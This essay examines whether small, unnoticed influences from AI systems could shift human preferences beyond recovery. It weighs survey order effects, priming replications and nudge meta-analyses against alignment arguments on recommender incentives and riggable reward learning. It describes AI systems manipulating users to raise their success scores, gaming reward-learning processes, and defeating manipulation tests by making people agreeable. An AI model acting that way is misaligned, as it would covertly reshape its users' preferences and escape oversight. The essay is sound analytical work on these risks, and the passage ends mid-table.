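# How small, unnoticed influences from AI systems could shift human preferences beyond recovery

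## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

An AI system that serves people's preferences has to find out what those preferences are, by asking people, logging what they choose, or predicting. It then shows people something and uses their response to decide what to show next. One familiar proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, is to build systems whose objective is to satisfy human preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, object that this plan is futile unless its designers acknowledge that AI systems also change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. A stronger claim is that many small influences, each too slight to notice, could change a person's preferences so much that nobody would correct the result, because the person who would have to object has changed too.

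In an invented example, a woman starts using an AI assistant in January to draft her messages, pick her evening reading and plan her weekends. She likes long walks with a group of friends and reads mostly history. The assistant offers two or three options at a time, with the one she is most likely to accept at the top, and she usually takes it. It drafts a reply to an invitation that is slightly more hesitant than she would have written, and it lists a short article above a long one. By December she spends most weekends at home, finds the group tiring and has not finished a history book since spring. She likes things this way. She cannot name the day she changed her mind because it never changed much in a single day. If a friend offered her a plan for getting her old weekends back, she would sincerely turn it down.

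The story could happen without a designer who wanted her indoors. It also doesn't prove that the assistant was responsible, since people's tastes change over a year anyway. To attribute the change to the assistant, we would need a baseline, meaning how her preferences would have changed without its influence.

### The terms

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another, and people reveal it in what they say or choose. Franklin and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any conscious or automatic mental process that makes a person like or dislike something. Their definition also covers habits and emotional reactions, but it is harder to test than the narrower one.

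Priming occurs when an earlier stimulus affects a person's later response without the person connecting the two. The word covers two different bodies of research. In word-recognition experiments, people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" a fraction of a second faster than people who have just read something unrelated. Other psychologists claimed that cues change behaviour, for instance that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Those claims have a poor replication record, and faster word recognition is not evidence that a cue will change what somebody does.

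Survey researchers use the word "priming" even more loosely. The Journalist's Resource quotes Wilson, a Berkeley professor, on why people answer a question about corporal punishment differently after a question about domestic violence. Wilson says the earlier topic works by "priming the similarities". This use is loose because the respondents have heard both questions and may well connect them.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording or ordering the same option or question differently. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982), a review of survey experiments, gives an example. Researchers presented respondents with the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and also with its exact reverse. If wording made no difference, the share agreeing with the statement would match the share disagreeing with its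 reverse, but 59.6 percent agreed with the statement and 43.2 percent disagreed with its reverse.

A nudge is a change in how someone presents choices that alters what people choose without removing options or changing incentives much. The standard example is organ donation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that switching from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations. A new default changes what people do, but it may not change what they want, and people who design nudges often defend them by saying they affect only behaviour. Franklin and colleagues doubt that defence, because behaviour often changes first and the preference follows.

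Preference drift is a gradual movement of a person's preferences over many interactions, whether or not anyone intends it. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Either can happen without the other; a single swindle, for example, is manipulation but not drift. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus in the literature on how to define manipulation, and they sort the definitions by how much weight each puts on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some of the definitions they review require an intention to influence. Under those, an assistant that simply reproduced habits from its training data would not be manipulating anyone.

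The most important word in the claim, "unrecoverable", describes a change that no remaining process would reverse, because those who would judge the change now endorse it. A change can be large or long-lasting without being unrecoverable. A smoker may crave cigarettes for thirty years while wishing she did not. Her wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and while it lasts it can still prompt her to change. The woman with the assistant has no such wish, but her change would still be recoverable if a friend, a diary or some institution could lead her to reconsider it.

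### What the order of two questions can do

In 1948 interviewers asked Americans two questions about newspaper reporters. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, gives the wording used when the questions were repeated in 1980. One question asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send home "the news as they see it". The other asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. The order of the questions varied between respondents, and the shares who said yes were as follows.

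| Order | Communist reporters in the US | American reporters in a Communist country |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters first | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters first | 73% | 90% |

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result in 1950, so it is often described as a 1950 survey. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) gives the lowest figure as 37 percent rather than 36. With either figure, support for admitting Communist reporters doubled when the order of the questions changed.

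The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Respondents who have just said that American reporters should be free to work in Russia feel some obligation to grant Russian reporters the same freedom in America, while those who have just refused it to the Communists feel some pressure to refuse it to the Americans too. Stark and colleagues argue that the effect occurs only when respondents accept the norm, favour one of the two parties, and do not think of fairness until the second question brings it to mind.

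Smith's breakdown of the 1980 answers fits this account. Among people who would admit Communist reporters, nearly everyone would also send American ones, whichever question came first. Among people who refused the Communists, support for American reporters was about 18 points lower when the question about Communists came first. The make-up of each group differs somewhat between the two orders, so the comparison is rough, but the effect is clearly concentrated among people who had just committed themselves to a refusal. Smith describes them as consciously trying to make their answers consistent.

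Because of that last point, the survey shows only that a judgement can depend on presentation, not that the influence goes unnoticed. A respondent may know very well that fairness is on her mind, though she cannot see how she would have answered if the interviewer had started with the other question.

The effect has persisted since the Cold War, though it is weaker. Stark and colleagues report that the 1980 repeat found a considerably smaller shift than the original. They also reran a related experiment from 1947, which asked whether businesses and labour unions should be free to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, 14 percent of respondents said businesses should be free to give when that question came first, and 24 percent said so when it followed the question about unions. In the new American sample, the shift was about 5 points. The full project surveyed 25,640 people in 12 countries,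 and less educated respondents were no more susceptible than others. A Gallup poll of 1,385 US adults, described by The Journalist's Resource, found the same pattern for affirmative action. Asking about programmes for women first raised support for programmes for racial minorities, while asking about programmes for racial minorities first lowered support for programmes for women.

Kalton and Schuman note that researchers had often looked for effects of question order, even between closely related questions, without finding any. In their early results, a known order effect on opinions about abortion disappeared when other questions separated the two that had produced it. Smith, writing in the same year, cites other experiments in which order effects persisted despite such a gap. But a gap within an interview lasts only minutes, and the claim about AI depends on effects that last for months.

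It is also uncertain whether question order changes people's opinions or only what they report. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked families whether they earned more than a series of amounts. When interviewers started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5 percent reported $15,000 or more; when they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7 percent did. The order changed the answers without changing anyone's income. A sceptic can say the same about the reporters example, that the order changed the answers but not the opinions behind them. But there is no independent record of an opinion to check the answer against, as a payslip can be used to check reported income, and some alignment theorists conclude that many respondents had no settled value to measure.

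### Six premises

The claim about AI needs a good deal more than the survey can give it. Laid out in full, it has six premises.

1. **People partly form their preferences when someone asks for them.** According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, a report on an experiment with telephone interviews, many respondents consult only a sample of their beliefs on an issue, and earlier questions affect which beliefs come to hand. A later chapter by Smith, *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives figures from surveys in Chicago. Among people inclined to agree that government is responsible for welfare, 78 percent favoured more welfare spending when questions on that theme came just before. When questions about economic individualism came before instead, 53 percent did. Smith suspects that people without fixed attitudes are the easiest to sway, but he found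 only one weak sign of it.

2. **Preference evaluation must present something to a person or predict their response.** Preference evaluation is any step in which a system's output is chosen or scored by what a person prefers, or is predicted to prefer. This premise is hard to dispute, since every list has a top and every question has a wording. Prediction does not escape the problem, because the data behind it come from people who were responding to some earlier presentation. Franklin and colleagues add that commercial recommender systems have largely given up asking for ratings and rely on behaviour, which is the very thing their recommendations alter.

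3. **Presentation moves the response, and the person does not notice.** The reporter survey supports the first half. The second half is awkward to test. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may itself prompt a yes.

4. **The shifts last and add up.** What matters here is retention, the share of an earlier shift in preference that is still present at the next interaction. If retention is near zero, a year of suggestions leaves the woman roughly where one suggestion would. One possible route to something more durable is the loop that Franklin and colleagues describe, in which people act on a suggestion, come to like what they have been doing, and so act that way again.

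5. **Something pushes the shifts in one direction.** Pushes in random directions would mostly cancel. The likeliest source of a steady push is an incentive to influence: the system scores better on its objective if people's preferences change in a certain way. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step, but that one which optimises engagement over many steps could shift a user gradually. They also warn that an incentive is no guarantee of the behaviour, because a system may have too little data or training to act on it. Nor is an incentive strictly necessary, since language models can pick up manipulative habits from the human writing they learn to imitate.

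6. **The person who would correct the change is the person who has changed.** Most faults in a product produce complaints. This one could produce satisfied customers, and a developer who checked the woman's ratings in December would find them excellent.

On its own, the premise that presentation changes people's answers implies only noisy measurement, a problem pollsters have dealt with for decades. If those changes also persist and keep going in the same direction, the noise becomes drift. The drift becomes unrecoverable only if the sixth premise also holds and there is no outside check.

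Some alignment theorists accept the whole argument. They reason that if people's values are determined by events that could have gone differently, a sufficiently capable AI system can determine those values by controlling the events.

Sceptics reject the third and fourth premises, pointing to priming's poor replication record and to the small, brief effects that presentation often has. They think the woman's assistant might sway her choice on a given Saturday, but that little of the effect would remain to build on by the next.

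A third group thinks the claim addresses the wrong question, because preferences change all the time and, as Carroll and colleagues note, many of the changes benefit people. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and would judge a change partly by the person's own preferences about how their preferences form.

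## The case that any judgement of preference opens this channel

Theorists who accept the whole argument start with objectives that depend on a person. In *User maximization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if engineers tell a system to optimise a quantity that includes an interaction with a user, they have told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI that chooses its policy (its whole way of behaving) to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The engineers may think of the instructions as fixed, but if the formula treats them as a variable, the system can also raise its score by getting the user to ask for something easier.

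The formula can be written like this:

P(success) = Σᵢ P(i | p) × P(done | i, p)

Here p is the policy and i is an instruction the user might give. P(done | i, p) is the probability that the system carries out i when asked. P(i | p) is the probability that the user gives i, which depends on p because the system's behaviour affects what she asks for.

Suppose the woman with the assistant asks it each Saturday either to organise a walk with her friends or to find her a film, and she asks for each half the time. A walk needs six people to agree on a time, so the assistant succeeds with only 60 percent of walks, against 99 percent of films, which gives an overall success rate of 79.5 percent. If its developers improve its scheduling so that it succeeds with 70 percent of walks, the overall rate rises to 84.5 percent. If instead the assistant mentions the chance of rain a little more often, and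 she comes to ask for a film nine times out of ten, the rate rises to 95.1 percent without any improvement in scheduling. These figures are invented, but whenever some requests are easier than others, changing what people ask for is one way to raise the success rate.

A companion entry, Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, extends the point to an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with at least human ability at most tasks. Yudkowsky argues that if pursuing any of its goals involves its users or programmers, then by default it has an instrumental incentive to influence them, meaning a reason to influence them in order to achieve something else. He says "by default" because he allows that designers might find a way to avert this.

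One remedy is to treat the user's instruction as fixed and score the system only on the request it has already received. This works for a single request, as long as the score does not depend on what the user asks for later. But an assistant that serves someone for years cannot keep acting on her original wishes without ignoring her when she really does change her mind.

### Values that depend on events

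An AI system has to let later events alter its estimate of what a person wants. Many of her preferences stay unsettled until an event settles them, such as a question, an argument with her brother or a week of bad weather. A system that can arrange such events can therefore determine her values. But if designers exclude all such events from the estimate, the system has too little to optimise, because she has no view yet on many questions. No one, for example, has a view yet on political disputes that will first arise fifty years from now.

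*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the manipulable half of the dilemma mathematically. It studies agents that learn a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, while already acting to maximise it. Such an agent can do better by changing the human feedback it learns from. The paper's running example is a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking yields 10 units of reward and medicine yields 1. The child can ask only one parent, and how much the choice of parent matters depends on what each would say.

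| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask | Name for this kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child does not know on which career | Nothing, since either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Nothing on average, but the choice decides the career whenever the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
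| The mother will certainly say banking and the father medicine | Pick the career by picking the parent | Riggable |

In the riggable case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother and learns nothing by asking. An interviewer who knows the results of the reporters survey can likewise choose which side has the majority by choosing which question to ask first.

An agent can manipulate even a process that it cannot bias on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that gets its colour from a coin flip and earns its reward if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent does better by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

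Only the uninfluenceable case avoids these problems, and it requires that the person's preference be settled before anyone asks. Plenty of preferences are. Someone who has disliked olives for thirty years will say so whatever order the questions come in. How serious the dilemma is therefore depends on how many of a person's preferences are unsettled. Answers to the question about Communist reporters differed by 37 points between the two orders, which suggests that at least 37% of respondents had an answer that depended on the order. On matters that people have thought about for years, the share could be close to zero.

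### A pleasant conversation and a yes-man

People also have meta-preferences about how others may influence them. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, doubts that using these to limit what the system does would be enough. Most people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most object to brainwashing people into obedience. Armstrong asks what happens if an AI becomes able to rewrite a person's goals in ten minutes of talk, so that the conversation is also brainwashing. People came to approve of conversation in a world where nobody could do that, and it is hard to tell how much their approval depends on this.

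His evidence that such a conversation is possible is thin. He points out that people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, which shows that a short encounter can change somebody a great deal. It doesn't show that a speaker could choose the change in advance, or produce it in almost anyone. But the worry doesn't depend on change happening that quickly. People judge a single suggestion or a reordered list by standards they formed when such things had small effects. A year of suggestions from one source might have a large effect on a person even though she would approve of each one.

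If people's approval of the method is a poor guide, a tester could look at how strongly the system optimises for one particular result. Armstrong explores this idea in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. Suppose a designer defines "satisfy human preferences" as pursuing every possible goal that the person agrees to, then adds a bonus of 100 points to one goal, say watching films. If the system cannot affect what the person agrees to, the bonus makes no difference to its behaviour, because she either has that goal or she doesn't. If it can affect what she agrees to, the bonus gives it a reason to turn her into a film lover. A tester could run several versions of the system, each with the bonus on a different goal. If the person's final values changed to match the bonus, the system would be manipulating her rather than learning her values.

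Armstrong then explains why the test fails. The system might turn the person into someone who agrees to anything it suggests. Such a person is useful under almost any version of the objective, so every trial could end with the same sort of person and the tester would wrongly conclude that no manipulation had occurred. A mild version could be as ordinary as the woman's habit of accepting the option at the top of her assistant's list, which would help an assistant that scored better on walks just as much as one that scored better on films.

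### Tasks with an outside check

Some tasks seem to escape the problem. A proof checker applies fixed rules, and a load test measures whether a bridge can carry forty tonnes. A system scored by either test gains nothing by changing anybody's taste in proofs or bridges. But the only check on an essay, a holiday plan or personal advice may be whether somebody likes it. If that person's standards change, the measured quality changes too, and no independent test would reveal the difference.

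But people's preferences also enter the checkable tasks at an earlier point, when someone decides which theorem is worth proving and whether a short proof that nobody can follow is better than a long, clear one. The bridge's owners must choose a site and weigh the cost against the safety margin and the view. If they ask an AI system to set out the options, they are again judging a presentation. Kumar and Garrabrant observe in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even a task as abstract as puzzle solving carries some information about the people who designed the puzzles.

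Still, the "any" in the theorists' claim is too strong. If the owners settle the site and the budget before they consult an AI system, its output cannot have influenced those choices. The channel opens when people see what a system produces and their later judgements affect what it does next or which version the developers keep. Most uses of a personal assistant fit that description, but much of engineering fits it only partly.

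### AI that knows little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant propose putting more effort into systems without human models, meaning models of human preferences, approval or thinking. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking whether they approve. A system that optimises for approval can make it a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

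Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Engineers test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that mainly looks good, and the engineers can check it only with their own judgement. They lack what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. The paper compares the system to a student who prepares for a test from past tests instead of the material, which makes the mark an increasingly poor measure of what the student knows.

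They also worry that a small bug could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them, because the two are close in design. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and then adjust the system are still selecting for designs that get past them, though this pressure is weaker because it acts less often.

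*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Yudkowsky's wiki Arbital, similarly proposes an AI that carries out limited tasks and may not model minds in more detail than an approved list allows. It could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology. The entry concedes that the restriction is very severe, and a commenter predicts that developers would not accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

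Researchers who favour human oversight have a different objection. If people correct a system's reasoning as well as its results, the system will learn about people from the corrections. A ban on human models would therefore mean giving up that kind of oversight, and a system that learned to reason without it might reason in ways nobody understands. They add that how much a system learns about people depends more on the task than on the source of the feedback, since physics requires little knowledge of people and marketing requires a great deal. Supporters of the ban reply that it makes inspection easier, because an inspector could more easily tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

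This is a choice between two risks in scientific and engineering work, but there is hardly any choice for the woman's assistant, because its job is to model what she likes.

### An experiment on steering what people say they prefer

One experiment on whether people's judgements can be moved in practice was meant to improve AI training. Many developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximise it. The algorithm has to assume some rule by which people choose, and if the assumption is wrong, it infers the wrong reward function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's choices to fit the assumption.

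Participants learned the scoring of a simple game in which a van crosses a grid. Each move loses a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules. Under "partial return", the better path is the one that has collected more points so far, and under "regret" it is the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. The rules can disagree. For example, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one under partial return, but buying either was a mistake under regret.

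Control groups received no steering. In the first experiment, participants judged 35 to 50 pairs each, and the researchers showed them each path's partial return or regret. In the second, they taught people to apply a rule, with practice and feedback. In the third, they taught the rule in the van game and then tested people on a different game, set in space. In the fourth, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The shares of choices that matched the target rule were as follows.

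| Method | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, test on a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
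| Teach the rule, test on a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures had a large effect in both directions. Changing the question, the closest of these methods to a slight and unnoticed influence, moved choices by about 10 points towards partial return and had no clear effect for regret. Even that 10-point shift is less certain than it looks, because each group's choices, about 430 in all, came from only nine people. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, but the statistical tests compare choices rather than people.

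A fifth experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to random places. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to steer people towards a third rule, which also takes into account how promising the van's final position is. It had no significant effect on their use of that rule, but by one measure it significantly moved their choices towards regret. So wording can shift people's choices in a direction the designer didn't intend.

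Participants in the teaching experiments were largely doing as they were told. The researchers told them which rule to use, and those taught partial return then had to say which path had the highest "score so far". Asked afterwards how often they agreed with that rule, this group gave an average rating of 4.2, on a scale where 7 means always. Those taught regret gave their rule 6.3. People were therefore expressing preferences by a rule they only partly accepted, and an algorithm trained on their answers could not detect this.

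Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aimed to change how people express preferences and not the underlying reward function. This was easy in their game because they had taught everyone the scoring in advance. The results therefore support the premise that presentation changes responses, but they are not evidence that anyone came to want something different or that the effect lasted beyond the session. In most conditions, the algorithm also learned a better reward function from the steered answers, as intended. Another reason the researchers give for steering is that some rules make the algorithm's job easier. A system that optimised its own score could use the same sensitivity to presentation regardless of accuracy.

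### How wide the channel is

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for such a channel. It uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with the system's decision and its score marked. The system has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its score by influencing that variable. In the paper's example, an algorithm recommends posts to a user and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. To isolate the effect of opinions, we can compare how often she clicks after seeing an ordinary post with how often she would click if she saw the same post but held the opinions a more polarising one would have given her. If she would click more in the second case, her opinions are a route to a higher score.

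Yudkowsky's argument shows that such a route exists wherever the score depends on a person's response and the system's output can affect that response. But an arrow in a diagram doesn't show how strong the effect is. In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, a diagram permits an incentive if at least one set of numbers would produce it, and with other numbers the effect might be tiny or absent.

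In the example of the walks and films, better scheduling added 5 points to the assistant's success rate. To gain as much by influence alone, the assistant would have to move the share of film requests from 50 percent to about 63 percent. If its remarks about rain can move that share only to 51 percent, the gain is 0.4 of a point. A perfect optimiser would still pursue that gain if doing so had no drawbacks, but a real system would have to detect the effect among all the other reasons people stay in on a Saturday. Whether the one-point shift in film requests matters to the woman depends on whether the next Saturday starts from 51 percent or returns to 50.

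## The case that priming and nudges are too weak to matter

Sceptics doubt that a few remarks about rain would shift the woman's choices by even one point. Psychologists once reported that much slighter cues changed people's behaviour, which made unnoticed influence easier to believe in. When other researchers repeated those experiments, most did not get the same results.

### The walking study

In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked 30 students at New York University to unscramble sentences, telling them it was a language test. Some students got words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about slowness, while the others got neutral words. As each student left, a confederate with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk down 9.75 metres of corridor. Students who had read the old-age words averaged 8.28 seconds, and the rest averaged 7.30. A repeat with 30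 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. No student thought the words had made a difference. In a separate check on 19 students, only one noticed a link with old age, and that student could not predict how it might affect behaviour.

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effects in the two walking experiments were roughly 1.1 and 0.8, which is surprisingly large for a word puzzle.

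Bargh and colleagues argued that a cue can only bring out behaviour that already suits the situation. They doubted, for example, that any of their students had gone on to buy property in Florida. The students were already going to walk down the corridor, so the words, if they had any effect, changed how fast they walked without giving them a new goal.

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, timing them with infrared sensors. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, so there was no sign that the words slowed them down.

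The team then tested whether the experimenters' own expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten new experimenters and told half that the old-age words would slow people down and half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first "participant" was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters could also tell which words each person had read, and they timed people with a stopwatch while the sensors ran. The average times for the 50 real participants, in seconds, were as follows.

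| What experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The sensors recorded slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors did not. The sensors also recorded people taking about 0.7 seconds longer when the experimenter expected slowness, whichever words they had read, which is more than the 0.4 seconds that the words added.

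With only ten experimenters, one or two unusually brisk ones could account for much of that gap. The printed words had no effect by themselves, which supports the sceptics, but if the gap is real, another person's manner seems to have changed how people walked, which counts against them. Doyen and colleagues conclude that unconscious priming exists but works differently from how psychologists had assumed.

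FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 1996 work. Both attempts, the Brussels study and a 2011 study by Pashler and colleagues, failed.

### Kahneman's change of mind

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, described priming effects as robust in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Yong reported in *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* that Kahneman later wrote an open email urging priming researchers to check one another's results.

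Replicability-Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) examined the statistical power of the studies behind Kahneman's chapter on priming. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect if the effect exists. According to Retraction Watch's *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*, the blog covered 31 studies from 12 articles, and all 31 had significant results although their median power was only 57 percent. With that much power, about 13 of them should have failed to find a significant result. Researchers had either left failures unpublished or adjusted their analyses until they succeeded.

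Kahneman replied in the blog's comments that he had put too much trust in small studies. The agreement between laboratories had impressed him, but he now saw such perfect agreement as a warning sign. He still believed that cues can prime actions, sometimes without the person being aware of the cue, but no longer believed that the effects were as large or as reliable as he had written.

The walking study has the same weakness. The largest meta-analysis of priming, which pooled the results of many studies, found an average effect of 0.37. If that were the true effect, an experiment with 15 people in each group would reach statistical significance about one time in six, and two such experiments would both reach it about one time in 37.

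### Two ways of counting the evidence

In *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies, Dai, Yang and colleagues concluded that priming is real and robust. An earlier meta-analysis by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, *On Priming Action*, covered 133 studies of incidentally presented words and found a similar average effect, with little sign of publication bias.

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications, which are attempts to repeat an experiment as exactly as possible. They left the original studies out of the average. Only 17 percent of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and success depended heavily on who ran the replication.

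| Evidence | Number of studies | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of words, pooled by Weingarten and colleagues | 133 | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| All priming studies, pooled by Dai and colleagues | 351 | 0.37 |
| Replications with an original author on the team (Mac Giolla and colleagues) | 18 | 0.40 |
| Replications by independent teams (Mac Giolla and colleagues) | 52 | 0.002 |

Twelve of the 18 replications that included an original author succeeded, and none of the 52 independent ones did. With an effect of 0.37, a randomly chosen person who had seen the prime would outscore a randomly chosen person who had not about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for an effect of 0.002.

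Defenders of priming say it is sensitive to context, and that outsiders may miss conditions the original researchers know how to create. That would explain the pattern, but other researchers can't test the claim unless someone can state the conditions. Researchers may also tend to replicate findings they doubt, so the 49 findings in the sample may not be typical. Still, the independent estimate is precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.03 to 0.03. If the original effects were typically a third of a standard deviation, it is hard to see how 52 attempts could have missed them all.

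The 2023 average may also be too high. Replicability-Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical review, notes that small studies in the pool reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that small studies with null results went unpublished. One correction, by Dai and colleagues themselves, lowers the average to 0.29. In preregistered studies, where researchers fix their analysis in advance, the review puts the effect at about 0.02, though only three of the pool's 224 reports mentioned preregistration. It also reports that 84 percent of the effects came from cues people could plainly see, and that only 38 percent came from studies that questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. So even if the average is right, much of it may come from people knowingly responding to a visible cue.

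### The kinds of priming that survive

People recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. Of the priming effects, this one has held up most clearly, and nobody in this dispute denies it, but it is usually brief. In the discussion under Kahneman's comment at Replicability-Index, one researcher said that the effects of masked words, which appear too briefly for people to notice, last only seconds. Another cited experiments in which faster recognition disappeared when the two words were more than 15 seconds apart. A third objected that the same experiments had found longer-lasting effects when people had to judge a word's meaning. An influence that disappears in 15 seconds could affect which film the woman clicks on, but it would be gone by the next Saturday.

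Priming also works better when researchers show the same person many cues and compare that person's responses across them. Both sides of the priming debate accept that this design makes results more repeatable, partly because stable differences between people no longer add noise to the comparison. Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded such studies because most did not report the statistics needed for the analysis. Their near-zero average therefore applies to single cues tested on separate groups of people.

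There is also some evidence that hidden cues can strengthen a need people already have. For instance, thirsty people who see drink-related cues choose a drink slightly more often.

Effects on judgement matter more to the argument about AI than effects on walking, but a classic finding about judgement has also replicated poorly. In 1979 Srull and Wyer reported that people who had read hostile phrases went on to judge a man as more hostile. When McCarthy and colleagues repeated the experiment across several laboratories in 2018, the effect was close to zero.

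Even if a prime changes what someone does, it may not have changed what they want. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues distinguish activating a value from changing it. In one of their 2009 experiments, words about achievement made people solve more of a puzzle and help an experimenter less, by activating values they already held. To change how much people cared about a value, the researchers openly gave them feedback that left them dissatisfied with how far they lived up to it.

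### Framing without priming

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that psychologists were wrong to treat priming and framing as evidence for the same claim, that slight changes in people's surroundings easily change their judgements. If priming worked, a dirty desk or a picture of banknotes would change people's moral judgements. Knobe says that they don't, but that rewording a choice still reliably changes people's answers.

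His example is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes are described by lives saved, one saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Most people prefer the certain option. When the same programmes are described by deaths, 400 people die for certain under the first, and there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second. Most people prefer the gamble when they read this version.

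Knobe suggests, as one possibility, that people's intuitions are stable even when their answers change with the wording of a choice. They may have one intuition that the safe option is right under the first wording, another that the gamble is right under the second, and a third that the answer cannot depend on the wording. These intuitions contradict each other, but each can last for years. Knobe compares this to a visual illusion, which we go on seeing after we know it is one. The evidence he relies on counts against social priming, but it doesn't challenge the finding that priming speeds up word recognition.

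If he is right, a theory of AI influence can no longer assume that small cues can push a mind almost anywhere. It can keep its first premise, that many preferences have no settled value until someone asks. A person with two steady intuitions that conflict has no single answer for a system to discover, and whoever writes the question decides which intuition the person will rely on to answer it. The reporters survey fits this reading, since distrust of Communists and a belief in fair treatment could both have been stable.

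### Nudges

A nudge is usually more visible than a prime, and governments have tested nudges on a large scale. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Later that year, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, using statistical models to correct for unsuccessful studies going unpublished. The corrected average was 0.04, and it was unclear whether the true average differed from zero. Because the effects varied a lot, Maier and colleagues allowed that some nudges may work even if the average one does nothing.

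DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 trials with about 23 million people. They included unpublished trials, so DellaVigna and Linos did not have to guess at missing studies.

| Trials | Average rise in the share who did what the nudge encouraged | Rise relative to the control group |
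|---|---|---|
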